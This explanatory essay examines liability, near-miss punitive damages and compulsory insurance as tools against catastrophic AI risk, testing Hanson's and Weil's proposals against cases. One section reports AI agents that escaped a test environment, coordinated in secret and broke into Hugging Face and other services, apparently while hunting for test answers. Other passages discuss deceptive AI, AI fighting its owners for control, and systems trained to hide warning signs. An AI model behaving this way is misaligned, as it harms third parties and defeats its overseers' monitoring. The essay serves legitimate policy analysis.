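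Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, also reports that some of Anthropic's indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses, have no upper limit. The company's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

OpenAI is harder to judge. It made operating losses of $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10.9 billion in the third, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). It had also just raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, in the first part of a round that might reach $20 billion, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. Investors have therefore tolerated about $21 billion of operating losses in six months, slightly more than the liability in Trout's test. At that valuation,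 raising $20 billion would mean selling less than 2% of the company.

But investors were paying for growth, and they might be less willing to pay for an accident. Their confidence can also change for other reasons. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. OpenAI could probably pay a $20 billion liability if its business were otherwise healthy, but the accident that created the liability might also make it impossible to raise the money.

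| Developer | Evidence of ability to pay | $20 billion liability | $500 billion liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | Hundreds of billions in net assets each (2025) | Yes | Doubtful |
| Anthropic | About $237 billion in cash and investments after its share sales | Yes | Less than half |
| SpaceX, which now owns xAI | Raised $85.7 billion in June 2026 | Probably, if SpaceX itself is liable | No |
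| OpenAI | Large losses, but continued access to investors | Probably, if investors stay | No |
| Mistral, Cohere | Mistral valued at about $6 billion, Cohere's annualised revenue about $100 million (2025) | No | No |

The $20 billion test helps determine whether commercially available insurance would make a difference, but catastrophic harm could be much larger. Weil and colleagues mention damages in the hundreds of billions from the failure of an AI system that controls critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, Weil imagines a disaster that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the harm would be $10 trillion, which is about 42 times Anthropic's funds after its share sales and would make every company in the table judgment-proof.

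### What a rich developer still has to lose

Anthropic's wealth would be enough to change its decision in the main example. With $237 billion at stake, halving a 1% chance of disaster is worth about $1.2 billion a year, so it would adopt the $0.5 billion precaution without any insurance. It would still refuse a $2 billion precaution, although society would gain $2.5 billion.

Anthropic's shareholders might lose more than the company's cash in a disaster. At the $83 offer price, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, mostly because investors expected future profits, which Shavell's model leaves out. If a disaster would destroy the company, shareholders have more to lose than the $500 billion of harm in the example, and a precaution that halves the risk is worth up to $5.5 billion a year to them. The prospect of this loss could encourage care, even though victims couldn't collect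 the $1.1 trillion because much of that value would disappear in the disaster.

At the same valuation, shareholders would lose $55 billion if the precaution required a three-month pause that let competitors get ahead and cut the company's value by 5%. That is ten times what they would gain from a year of lower risk. This supports Trout's view that the race between developers distorts their decisions more than a lack of assets does. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day it listed that it would not bend to business pressure over safety. That may reduce the share price's influence on the company's decisions, but it leaves safety dependent on the founders' judgment.

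Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk would not behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This is a reasonable argument against relying on asset requirements, but a weaker one against insurance. A company that has no accident keeps its cash reserve however it behaves, whereas a well-priced premium gives it a reason to improve safety every year.

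Even so, $20 billion of compulsory cover would add little to the richest developers' incentive to reduce risk. It would raise the amount Anthropic has at stake by about 8%, from $237 billion to $257 billion. A start-up with $1 billion of assets would have $21 billion at stake, and its yearly gain from halving a 1% risk would rise from $5 million to $105 million. The mandate would therefore mainly affect small developers, which may not build the most dangerous models.

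Insurers would struggle to offer the richest developers much more than that. Trout puts the combined surplus of all American property and liability insurers, meaning their assets minus what they owe, at about $1.1 trillion. Anthropic's funds after its share sales are more than a fifth of that, and insurers need their surplus for hurricanes, fires and every other risk they cover. Compulsory insurance works best against judgment-proofness when the insurer is much richer than the company it covers, which is often no longer true for the largest AI developers.

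## Charging for near misses

No court can collect damages after human extinction, and a developer that causes a large enough disaster will go bankrupt before it has paid for most of the harm. One proposed solution is to charge developers far more than the actual harm when they cause a near miss, meaning a harm small enough to compensate that could easily have become a catastrophe. The argument has four steps:

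1. Nobody can make a developer pay for the worst catastrophes after they happen.
2. Those catastrophes share causes with smaller and more common harms.
3. Extra damages for the smaller harms therefore give developers a reason to remove the shared causes.
4. Compulsory insurance ensures that there is money to pay those damages.

The claim about shared causes is the hardest to establish. Hanson defends it in *Foom Liability* by arguing that a scenario that requires so many conditions should have many partial versions. An AI system might try to hide its plans and get caught, or break free of its owners without the range of abilities it would need to do lasting damage. A developer that watched its systems closely enough to prevent these failures would probably also be less likely to cause the full disaster.

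### Hanson's formula

Under Hanson's proposal, a developer whose AI system hurts someone would owe:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum added to it, and F is a multiplier greater than 1. N is how many of these eight conditions contributed to the harm:

1. The system was improving itself.
2. It acted as an agent.
3. It could do a wide range of tasks.
4. It intentionally deceived people.
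5. Its owners monitored it negligently.
6. Its values had changed greatly.
7. It fought its owners for control of itself.
8. It stole other people's property.

Suppose that H and M are $10 million each. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented, except where a source supplies them.)

| Conditions that contributed | Damages if F is 2 | Damages if F is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $80 million | $180 million |
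| 4 | $320 million | $1.6 billion |
| 6 | $1.3 billion | $14.6 billion |
| 8 | $5.1 billion | $131 billion |

A closer miss costs more because each further condition met multiplies the damages by F. M matters when a system does something alarming but causes little harm. With M at $10 million, F at 2 and four conditions met, a developer whose system caused only $10,000 of harm would still owe about $160 million.

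Hanson leaves the values of M and F open. He wants a policy that people can support whatever they think the odds of a takeoff are. If those odds are low, the conditions should rarely occur together and developers will rarely owe much. Yudkowsky, who is far more worried than Hanson, said that if the whole world enforced such a rule, he "could see it actually helping."

The liability would be strict, so a developer would have to pay even if it had been careful. Courts usually hold drivers liable only if they failed to take reasonable care, but they hold people who use dynamite or keep tigers liable however careful those people were, partly because it's hard to say how much care would be enough. Hanson thinks the same difficulty applies to AI that might undergo a takeoff.

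In 2024 he added a note proposing that victims get little more than their actual loss, with the rest of the damages going to a much wider group. Otherwise, someone who stood to collect $320 million for a $10 million loss would have little reason to prevent it. (The note refers to D, the total damages, but it makes sense only if he meant H.)

### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes basing the extra charge on an estimate of the catastrophe that didn't happen. Juries would impose it as punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss.

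His main example, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its overseers. The drug then harms 100 participants, at a cost of $100,000 each. The system is clearly not doing what its operators want, and they are lucky that its failure is so limited. If a jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

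Some injuries say more than others about the risk of catastrophe, and Weil gives a formula that allows for this in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. With U in place of his N, to avoid confusion with Hanson's, a victim's punitive damages are:

S = U × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

U is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm. EP measures how much precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injuries also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they cut it by 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

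Suppose a system causes $5 million of harm by deceiving people and another $5 million by making arithmetic mistakes, and U is $2 billion. If EP is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the mistakes, the average is 0.6. Victims of the deception share about $1.67 billion in punitive damages, and victims of the mistakes share about $330 million. The developer therefore has much more reason to prevent deception than arithmetic mistakes.

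Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil objects that the formula is fairly arbitrary and gives every condition equal weight. Many conditions are also matters of degree, so a court would still have to decide whether a system that was "sorta kinda self-improving" counted. Weil would accept a formula set by legislation if it tracked the risk well and its terms were easy to estimate, but he doesn't think anyone can write one yet.

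Hanson's rule also ignores how bad the catastrophe might have been. Damages would be the same for a system that risked a $1 billion computer outage and one that risked a pandemic, if both did equal harm and met the same number of conditions. Weil's rule would distinguish them, but only if a jury could estimate two very uncertain risks.

### When near misses are rare

The rarer near misses are, the more each one has to cost. Suppose a developer has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an uninsurable expected harm of $100 million a year. To make the developer bear that cost through near misses alone, the damages for each one must equal $100 million divided by the annual chance of a near miss:

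| Chance of a near miss each year | Damages needed for each one |
|---|---|
| 50% | $200 million |
| 5% | $2 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion |
| 0.1% | $100 billion |

Weil's clinical-trial example leaves out this step. Its $2 billion award is the right size only if a near miss was certain. If the chance was 5%, the developer could have expected to pay just $100 million for a risk worth $2 billion, so the award should have been $40 billion. His formula makes this correction if CT is the compensable harm expected beforehand, as he defines it, but not if CT is the harm the system actually did, which he later suggests estimating.

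These awards can easily exceed what a developer can pay. If a developer and its insurers can pay at most $20 billion, and near misses have a 0.1% chance each year, its expected payment is $20 million a year, a fifth of the expected harm. If a sudden takeoff would come with no near misses, the expected payment under this rule is zero, however large the damages are.

In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that his proposal would not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to produce warning shots, his term for near misses. He sees no strong reason to think such catastrophes are typical, but told AXRP that this is a real uncertainty. He also points out that the rule depends on what developers expect. It could work without anyone ever paying if developers thought near misses were likely and took enough care to avoid them, but developers who were confident that none would happen could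 ignore it.

Even a tiny chance of extinction also implies an enormous charge. Weil suggests that a developer whose system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction should pay a millionth of the value of what would be lost. At $10 million per life, and counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the charge would be $80 billion. If the chance of a near miss were 5%, the damages for one would have to be $1.6 trillion for the expected payment to reach $80 billion. That is more than the combined surplus of all American property and liability insurers, so the near miss would be uninsurable too.

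A partial charge could still be useful. A developer that faces only a tenth of the right charge will take any precaution whose benefits are at least ten times its cost, and there may be many of these while developers are neglecting basic precautions.

### How much cover to require

The writer Peter McCluskey supports Hanson's approach and wants the most ambitious AI laboratories worldwide to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He worries more about an overconfident developer than about a careful one that knowingly takes a 5% chance of extinction. The overconfident developer might ignore the danger of extinction but still respond to an insurer that saw a 5% chance of the developer's system starting a minor war.

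McCluskey says he first saw Hanson's proposal as almost a total ban on advanced AI. If investors put up full collateral and earned an extra 6% return, the capital alone would cost $600 million a year for $10 billion of cover and $6 billion a year for $100 billion. The largest developers could probably afford the lower figure, but a start-up with $100 million of revenue could not. Insurers might also refuse to sell the cover at any price, since the largest reported cover for an AI developer is $300 million.

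Weil would allow developers to self-insure if their investors supplied enough capital. Anthropic could do this easily with its $237 billion, so the requirement would mainly stop its smaller competitors. His broader reply is that a developer shouldn't release a system if it can't persuade an insurer or its own investors to bear the risk. This is reasonable when they refuse because the system is too dangerous. But insurers also refuse risks they don't understand, and investors may lack the money, so a requirement of this size would probably block some projects that were worth the risk.

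McCluskey's own forecast is not very encouraging. Assuming an international agreement to require the insurance, he gives these rough odds:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| A permanent ban in practice | 5% |
| A ban that some developers evade | 55% |
| A delay of a year or two and better safety research | 10% |
| A few large companies control development | 10% |
| Developers carry on regardless | 20% |

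He puts the chance of an important safety benefit at about 5%, and thinks the situation is dangerous enough to make that chance well worth taking. Someone less worried about extinction could accept all his probabilities and still reject the policy.

The amount of cover a developer can buy also determines which harms call for punitive damages. Weil told AXRP that existing policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, and suggested assuming a low limit until a developer proves it can get more. If a developer could buy $100 billion of cover, ordinary damages would deal with harms up to that amount, and only the risk of larger harms would count towards punitive damages.

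Some American states, including California and New York, generally don't allow companies to insure against punitive damages, because the punishment is supposed to fall on the wrongdoer. This undermines the last step of the argument, since victims could collect the extra damages only from the developer's own assets. Legislators could solve the problem by creating a separate, insurable charge for catastrophic risk. Allowing insurance would fit the charge's purpose, which is to make developers pay for a risk even if they meant no harm.

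New legislation is probably necessary. American courts normally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, and are reluctant to let them greatly exceed the victims' actual losses. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times those losses. He thinks courts have the power to change these rules but probably won't. A law would also set the charge in advance, which matters if a takeoff could happen before the first lawsuit ended. It would have less effect on developers with few assets in the country, and almost none on governments that build AI themselves.

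### Hiding the warning signs

A charge on near misses could lead developers to prevent near misses without making catastrophes less likely. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of a near miss each year and would owe $2 billion in damages for one, so it expects to pay $100 million a year. For $30 million, it can train its systems not to do the things that usually get them caught. This halves the chance of a near miss but leaves the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. A better safety programme would halve both chances but cost $60 million. Either measure would save the developer $50 million a year in expected damages, so it chooses the cheaper one.

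Weil's formula could prevent this. If a superficial fix made near misses half as common without changing the risk of catastrophe, the damages for each would double to $4 billion, and the developer would still expect to pay $100 million a year. A fixed formula like Hanson's makes no such adjustment. Weil's adjustment works only if the jury knows that near misses have become rarer and understands why, and if the developer can pay the larger award. It also fails if the developer eliminates near misses completely.

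Fear of lawsuits can also discourage developers from testing for dangers and disclosing what they find. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) warns that a company's safety tests can later help a plaintiff prove that its product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. Fear of lawsuits may even favour riskier ways of releasing a model, such as letting anyone download it. If criminals use a downloaded model, victims may struggle to prove which model it was, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can keep records of how people use it.

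Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes this worse, because a careful developer gets no credit for testing. He prefers negligence, under which good testing can be a defence, together with regulators or neutral experts who make sure developers investigate risks. A supporter of near-miss charges could reply that an insurer would also demand evidence of safety before selling a policy. That would give developers some reason to test, but they could still choose which results to show the insurer.

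Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability gives a developer no reason to limit a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. Negligence liability does, since a jury might excuse a developer that had limited the damage. Weil's punitive damages would also give it a reason. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer can release either a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage or one with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion or $50 billion. But if the chance of a near miss were 5%, the full award after one would be $200 billion for the first model and $1 trillion for the second, and a developer with less than $1 trillion could not pay the second award.

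### Estimating harm that did not happen

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that courts could estimate how a small harm relates to an uninsurable one. He expects their awards to be erratic and to give developers little idea of what to fix. Developers might then decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety. He would prefer the government to charge developers in advance, with fees based on expert estimates of risk.

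Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends at least implicitly on an estimate of that risk, and that juries would have more information for their estimates than a regulator has beforehand. They would know how the system had failed and could hear from experts on both sides. He suggests using tests to estimate how likely the system was to be capable of causing each kind of catastrophe, and how likely it was to do so if it could. Multiplying these two probabilities by the size of each catastrophe and adding up the results would give a minimum figure for U, since the tests would miss some dangers.

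The estimate should reflect what a reasonable developer could have known when it released the system. An accident can reveal flaws that the developer should have noticed, but it doesn't prove that a catastrophe was likely. Jurors who have just heard from injured people may find it hard to separate evidence of flaws from evidence that a catastrophe was likely.

Weil also argues that juries don't have to be accurate in each case, as long as they aren't biased on average. This is true only if developers can pay the full award. Suppose the right award is $20 billion and a jury is equally likely to award $1 billion or $39 billion. The average is correct, but a developer that can pay no more than $20 billion would expect to pay only $10.5 billion. Erratic awards weaken the incentive even when unbiased, and would also make the insurance more expensive.

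### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later found that the agents had breached four other services, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis that's costing OpenAI millions* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic then investigated its own models and found three unrelated cases. Forlini adds that a more frightening version of the hack could have reached a bank or a hospital.

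These incidents are good evidence that AI can cause smaller harms before a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence that a sudden takeoff would produce a near miss first, because the agents' behaviour developed over months. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach, and that OpenAI blamed alignment failures as much as security failures.

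Hanson's conditions are surprisingly hard to apply:

| Condition | What happened | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving | The agents were trying to pass a test | Probably not |
| Agentic | They acted together without human direction | Yes |
| Wide range of tasks | The models had broad abilities, but the test was about security | Contestable |
| Intentional deception | They coordinated in secret, but may not have meant to mislead anyone | Contestable |
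| Negligent monitoring | OpenAI missed earlier warnings | Probably |
| Greatly changed values | New behaviour emerged, perhaps in pursuit of the same goal | Contestable |
| Fighting for self-control | They escaped the test environment, apparently to find answers | Contestable |
| Stealing property | They entered other companies' systems to look for information | Contestable |

The case that OpenAI's monitoring was negligent is fairly strong. OpenAI's technical report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Forlini that constantly checking agents' records seemed like a basic precaution. A court would still have to decide whether OpenAI's monitoring fell below a reasonable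 standard at the time.

Deception is more doubtful. OpenAI said the agents had no malicious intent, and Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for test answers and may not have seen this as cheating. The same evidence makes it doubtful that they were fighting OpenAI for control. Theft depends on whether searching another company's data for answers counts as stealing property. Forlini notes that the law is unclear on whether AI agents are separate entities or extensions of the company that runs them.

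N is 2 if only the agentic and monitoring conditions count, and 7 if all five contestable conditions count too. If H and M are $10 million each and F is 2, the damages would be $80 million in the first case and $2.6 billion in the second, a 32-fold difference. This supports Weil's view that the formula would leave courts a lot of discretion. But his own rule might leave them at least as much. If one expert thought the agents had a 0.001% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and another thought 0.1%, U would be $10 million by the first estimate and $1 billion by the second.

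The actual harm is uncertain too. *AI-on-AI Incidents*, from the dispute-resolution firm JAMS, describes the extent of the harm and the companies' responsibilities as still under investigation. Forlini estimates that OpenAI used about $7 million worth of computing power to study the incident, but that was OpenAI's expense, not a loss to the victims.

Even the lower award might have encouraged better monitoring. If OpenAI had seen a 10% chance each year of having to pay $80 million, it would have had reason to spend up to $8 million a year on preventing such an incident. That is slightly more than Forlini's estimate of the cost of the computing power used in the investigation. Investors seem to have imposed little penalty, since they valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion later in the year. However, OpenAI's growth may have hidden some loss of confidence.

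However, a court can award damages only if somebody brings a claim. Delangue initially asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to cyber defence, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Neither was a lawsuit. Companies that depend on AI developers may often prefer cooperating with them to suing them, so the rule might need a public authority that could bring claims itself.

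The authority would also need access to the developer's records. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. A court would need records going back at least to May to judge whether OpenAI had monitored its agents negligently or whether the agents' values had changed.

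## Moral hazard and insurers as safety inspectors

Compulsory insurance helps ensure that victims get paid, but it takes away some of the policyholder's reason to prevent harm. This moral hazard can arise when a firm notices that spending on safety no longer saves it money, even if the firm is neither fraudulent nor reckless.

Consider a firm with a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. For $3 million a year it can cut the chance to 1%, which reduces the expected loss by $10 million. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented, except where a source supplies them.) An uninsured firm that could afford the whole loss would take the precaution. With insurance, the decision depends on the contract:

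| Contract | What the firm saves each year by taking the precaution | Worth $3 million? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $10 million | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Firm bears the first $100 million, flat premium | $1 million | No |
| Firm bears the first $300 million, flat premium | $3 million | Break-even |
| Full cover, $5 million discount for the precaution | $5 million | Yes |

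Making the firm bear $300 million of the loss works only if the firm has that much. A premium discount of at least $3 million would also work for poorer firms, but the insurer has to verify that the firm took the precaution. The precaution costs $3 million and saves $10 million in expected claims, so both sides can gain if verification costs less than $7 million.

Even the best contract in the table only gets the firm to do what it would have done uninsured. Trout starts his analysis from this point. Insurance can have a net regulatory effect, meaning that it prevents more harm than its moral hazard causes, only if firms were already careless without it. They might be careless because they have too few assets to pay for the harm, are racing competitors, underestimate the danger, or expect a government bailout.

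### The argument for regulation by insurance

Legal scholars call the use of insurers as private safety regulators "regulation by insurance". The argument for it has four premises:

1. Insurers bear the loss, so they gain when accidents become rarer.
2. They can observe how careful their customers are.
3. They can reward care through the premium or require it as a condition of cover.
4. These measures prevent more harm than the cover itself causes.

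The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue are leading supporters of using insurers as safety inspectors. As Trout describes their argument, insurers set standards and monitor behaviour as regulators do, and they verify harm and determine who caused it as courts do. They also fund safety research and lobby for stricter laws. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road-safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

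Insurers have a reason to reduce risk, even though risk creates the demand for their product. Once an insurer has sold a policy, every accident it prevents is a claim it doesn't have to pay. Large companies also buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it.

Some supporters of using insurance to make AI safer have a commercial interest in it. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit Benjamin Franklin with solving Philadelphia's fire crisis through insurance that rewarded safer building, and they think insurance can do the same for AI. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist co-founded AIUC, which would profit if insurance took on that role.

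The first premise is false if courts don't make companies pay for the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that premiums would then no longer reflect risk, even if the law made insurance compulsory. If courts made the firm in the example pay for only a tenth of the harm, the precaution would save its insurer $1 million a year instead of $10 million, so the insurer could not afford a $3 million discount.

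Many AI developers have their headquarters in California. The state's 2025 AI safety law requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards but, unlike a bill that the governor vetoed a year earlier, does not focus on making them liable for harm (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). An insurance mandate there would therefore have to rely mainly on ordinary tort law.

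The second premise is easier to satisfy for cars than for AI. Trout cites a study in which American drivers who let their insurers monitor them for a possible discount became 30% safer as a result. Insurers can easily record a driver's speed and braking. An AI developer's care includes how it trains a model, what it tests for and which warnings it acts on, and Trout concedes that almost all the expertise needed to judge this is inside the industry.

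Insurers may not yet be checking their policyholders closely either. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing AI agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, and a system can be adequate without being mature, but the gap is a reason to doubt that underwriters know how well their customers manage AI risk.

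Insurers that can't judge how careful a business is can still set premiums by its size and the industry it serves. A developer whose premium rises with each new use of its model may release the model less widely, even if it takes no more care with each release. Insurers can also require a safeguard without working out exactly what it's worth. Cyber insurers, for example, often require multi-factor authentication, a login check that needs more than a password.

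### Evidence from fuel tanks and pollution

The best evidence on whether pricing changes behaviour comes from underground fuel tanks at petrol stations. Old steel tanks corrode and leak into groundwater. An owner can greatly reduce the danger by fitting anti-corrosion equipment, and nearly eliminate it with a double-walled tank that doesn't corrode.

In the late 1980s, new federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak, from either a private insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged safe and dangerous petrol stations the same price. The funds in Michigan and Illinois ran out of money by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund, and station owners there had to buy private insurance priced according to their risk.

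In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) used 14 years of data on individual stations to compare tank leaks in Michigan with those in surrounding states that kept their state funds. After Michigan switched from its fund to private insurance, the share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to those states. This avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up. Private insurers had given owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks before they leaked.

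The comparison is fairly convincing because owners of safe and dangerous stations didn't choose different systems. The state funds were so cheap that both groups used them whenever they could. Michigan also expected more leaks than other states when it closed its fund, so the problem was not already going away there. Owners could have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but the penalty for failing to report one was $11,000 a day.

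However, stations in every state had some insurance. The study therefore shows that risk-based pricing leads to fewer accidents than flat pricing, but it doesn't show that either is better than no insurance. It supports the third premise more than the fourth. Boomhower's study of Texas oil producers comes closer to testing the fourth because it examined stricter insurance requirements.

*Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that insurance can also work where other policies don't. Fines after a leak have little effect on small firms that can escape them through bankruptcy, and firms ignore safety rules when regulators lack the staff to monitor them all. An insurer collects its premium before any leak and loses money if one happens. This is a good reason to expect insurance to have a net regulatory effect on small stations,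 many of which could not pay for a bad leak.

Evidence from China is less encouraging. Trout cites two studies of pollution liability insurance there. In his reading, Shiyi Chen and colleagues (2022) found that it made firms pollute more, while Beibei Shi and colleagues (2023) found at best a weak improvement. He concludes that insurance does little to reduce frequent, minor pollution but does reduce harm from catastrophes, in which he includes leaking tanks.

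The fuel-tank study doesn't really support that conclusion. The average leak cost about $125,000 to clean up, and Trout reserves "catastrophic" for losses above $100 million. Insurance may have worked for tanks because an insurer can easily find out a tank's age and material, whereas a factory's daily emissions are harder to check. If so, the Michigan results are a poor guide to AI catastrophes, which are large and have causes that are hard to inspect.

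### The cyber insurance record

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, because the technology changes quickly and much of the danger comes from software that many firms share. It's also the main evidence against regulation by insurance for AI. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff draw lessons from cyber insurance and argue that making developers pay for any harm their systems cause may not be the best way to make AI safe.

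One of their objections, as Trout summarises it, is that cyber insurers have struggled to judge each customer's technical defences and have relied on cruder measures such as the size of the business. This can keep an insurer profitable without making anyone safer. If an insurer charges two banks of similar size $1 million each, and one is three times as likely to suffer a breach, the premiums may cover the claims, but they give neither bank a reason to improve its defences. The healthy loss ratios in the earlier section on pricing are therefore weak evidence that cyber insurance reduces harm.

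The other objection is that a liability insurer can save money without preventing accidents. In the earlier example of a firm with a 2% chance of a $1 billion loss, the $3 million precaution saves the insurer $10 million a year in expected claims. Spending $1 million on legal work that halved victims' chance of proving their case would also save $10 million. If it had to choose, the insurer would prefer the legal work, even though it wouldn't prevent any injuries.

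Something like this has happened after cyberattacks. Trout reports that, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's research, insurers have hired lawyers who buried damaging information about breaches, which reduced their customers' liability but increased the risk of further harm. He cites similar findings about insurance for employers, where insurers mostly coached firms to avoid discrimination suits instead of helping them treat workers better. Trout calls this the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail. In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff on the Institute for Law & AI's website, he leaves open whether AI insurers will spread good practice or shield their customers with legal manoeuvring.

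Cyber insurers have had some success requiring safeguards. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, insurers' worries in the 2010s helped make multi-factor authentication standard. That is plausible, since many insurers won't cover a firm without it. But it is also cheap and effective, so firms had other reasons to adopt it, and nobody has shown how much more slowly it would have spread without insurers.

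Insurance can also change the behaviour of criminals. An attacker who knows that a company has ransomware cover may demand more from it, just as kidnappers may prefer a victim whose insurer will pay. A small group of kidnap insurers has worked hard to keep ransoms down. An AI developer's insurer would face a related problem with misuse, because it can inspect the developer but not the people who might use the developer's model to attack others.

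### When insurers have reason to inspect

Inspection is more worthwhile for large policies. If an insurer has one $1 billion policy and a $1 million inspection gets the customer to take the precaution, the insurer saves $10 million in expected claims. If it has 100 policies of $10 million each, the same improvement in a single customer saves only $100,000, less than the inspection costs. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Insurers can gather claims data from small policies and adjust later, but one loss on a large policy could be ruinous, so they have more reason to study the danger first.

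Competition can discourage insurers from paying for safety improvements. Suppose an insurer pays $15 million for a permanent improvement that saves $10 million a year in expected claims. After one year, a rival that paid nothing can win the safer customer with a lower premium, and the first insurer never recovers the remaining $5 million. A sole insurer would recover its money within two years. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two of the leading sceptics, raise this problem, and Trout agrees with them on this point.

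Insurers have sometimes shared the cost of safety research. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address the new hazards of electricity. They also describe the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data on medical malpractice, used them to develop best practices, and contributed to a sharp fall in deaths. These precedents are encouraging, but supporters of AI insurance have naturally picked cases in which cooperation worked.

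Strict liability also gives insurers more reason to inspect. Under negligence, courts often judge a company against the rest of its industry. Trout notes that an insurer covering the whole industry might then avoid research into better safeguards, because a higher standard could make all its customers liable. Strict liability removes that concern and leaves less to dispute in court, so preventing harm becomes a better way for insurers to save money.

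Strict liability also has drawbacks. Ramakrishnan's worry that careful developers get no credit for testing applies here too. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that many injured people already have health insurance. Strict liability would make companies buy cover for the same injuries, and customers would pay for the duplication through higher prices. He thinks this could outweigh the safety benefit. His objection applies most to common injuries, and probably less to a rule limited to catastrophes.

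A specialised insurer can afford experts who know one industry well, and even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that such insurers can be effective. Members of a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, also have reason to watch each other, because one member's accident costs all the others money. They also keep the savings from any safety research they pay for. Trout says that nearly all the prominent successes of regulation by insurance involve mutuals. That may partly be a selection effect, because firms that already trust each other are more likely to form a mutual.

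### Inspections at nuclear plants

American nuclear power has most of the conditions that favour inspection by insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers plants' liability to the public, insures only the nuclear industry and has a monopoly on some of the cover that the law requires. Trout reports that it has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff, regularly inspects plants, and adjusts each plant's premium based on its inspection score.

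The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 happened even though ANI already insured the industry. ANI's inspections may still have prevented other accidents, but the industry evidently thought it needed something stronger. Plant owners realised that one careless operator could turn the public against all of them, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and share good practice.

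A plant owner must belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, and INPO's inspections affect the premium. INPO also grades plants and relies heavily on poor performers being embarrassed in front of their peers. Trout considers the system unusually effective and credits it with raising safety standards across the industry.

It's hard to say how much of that improvement came from insurance. INPO relied on the government's power as well as its own. It once got a plant owner's two top executives removed by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could revoke the company's licence. A private inspector without a strong regulator behind it might have achieved much less.

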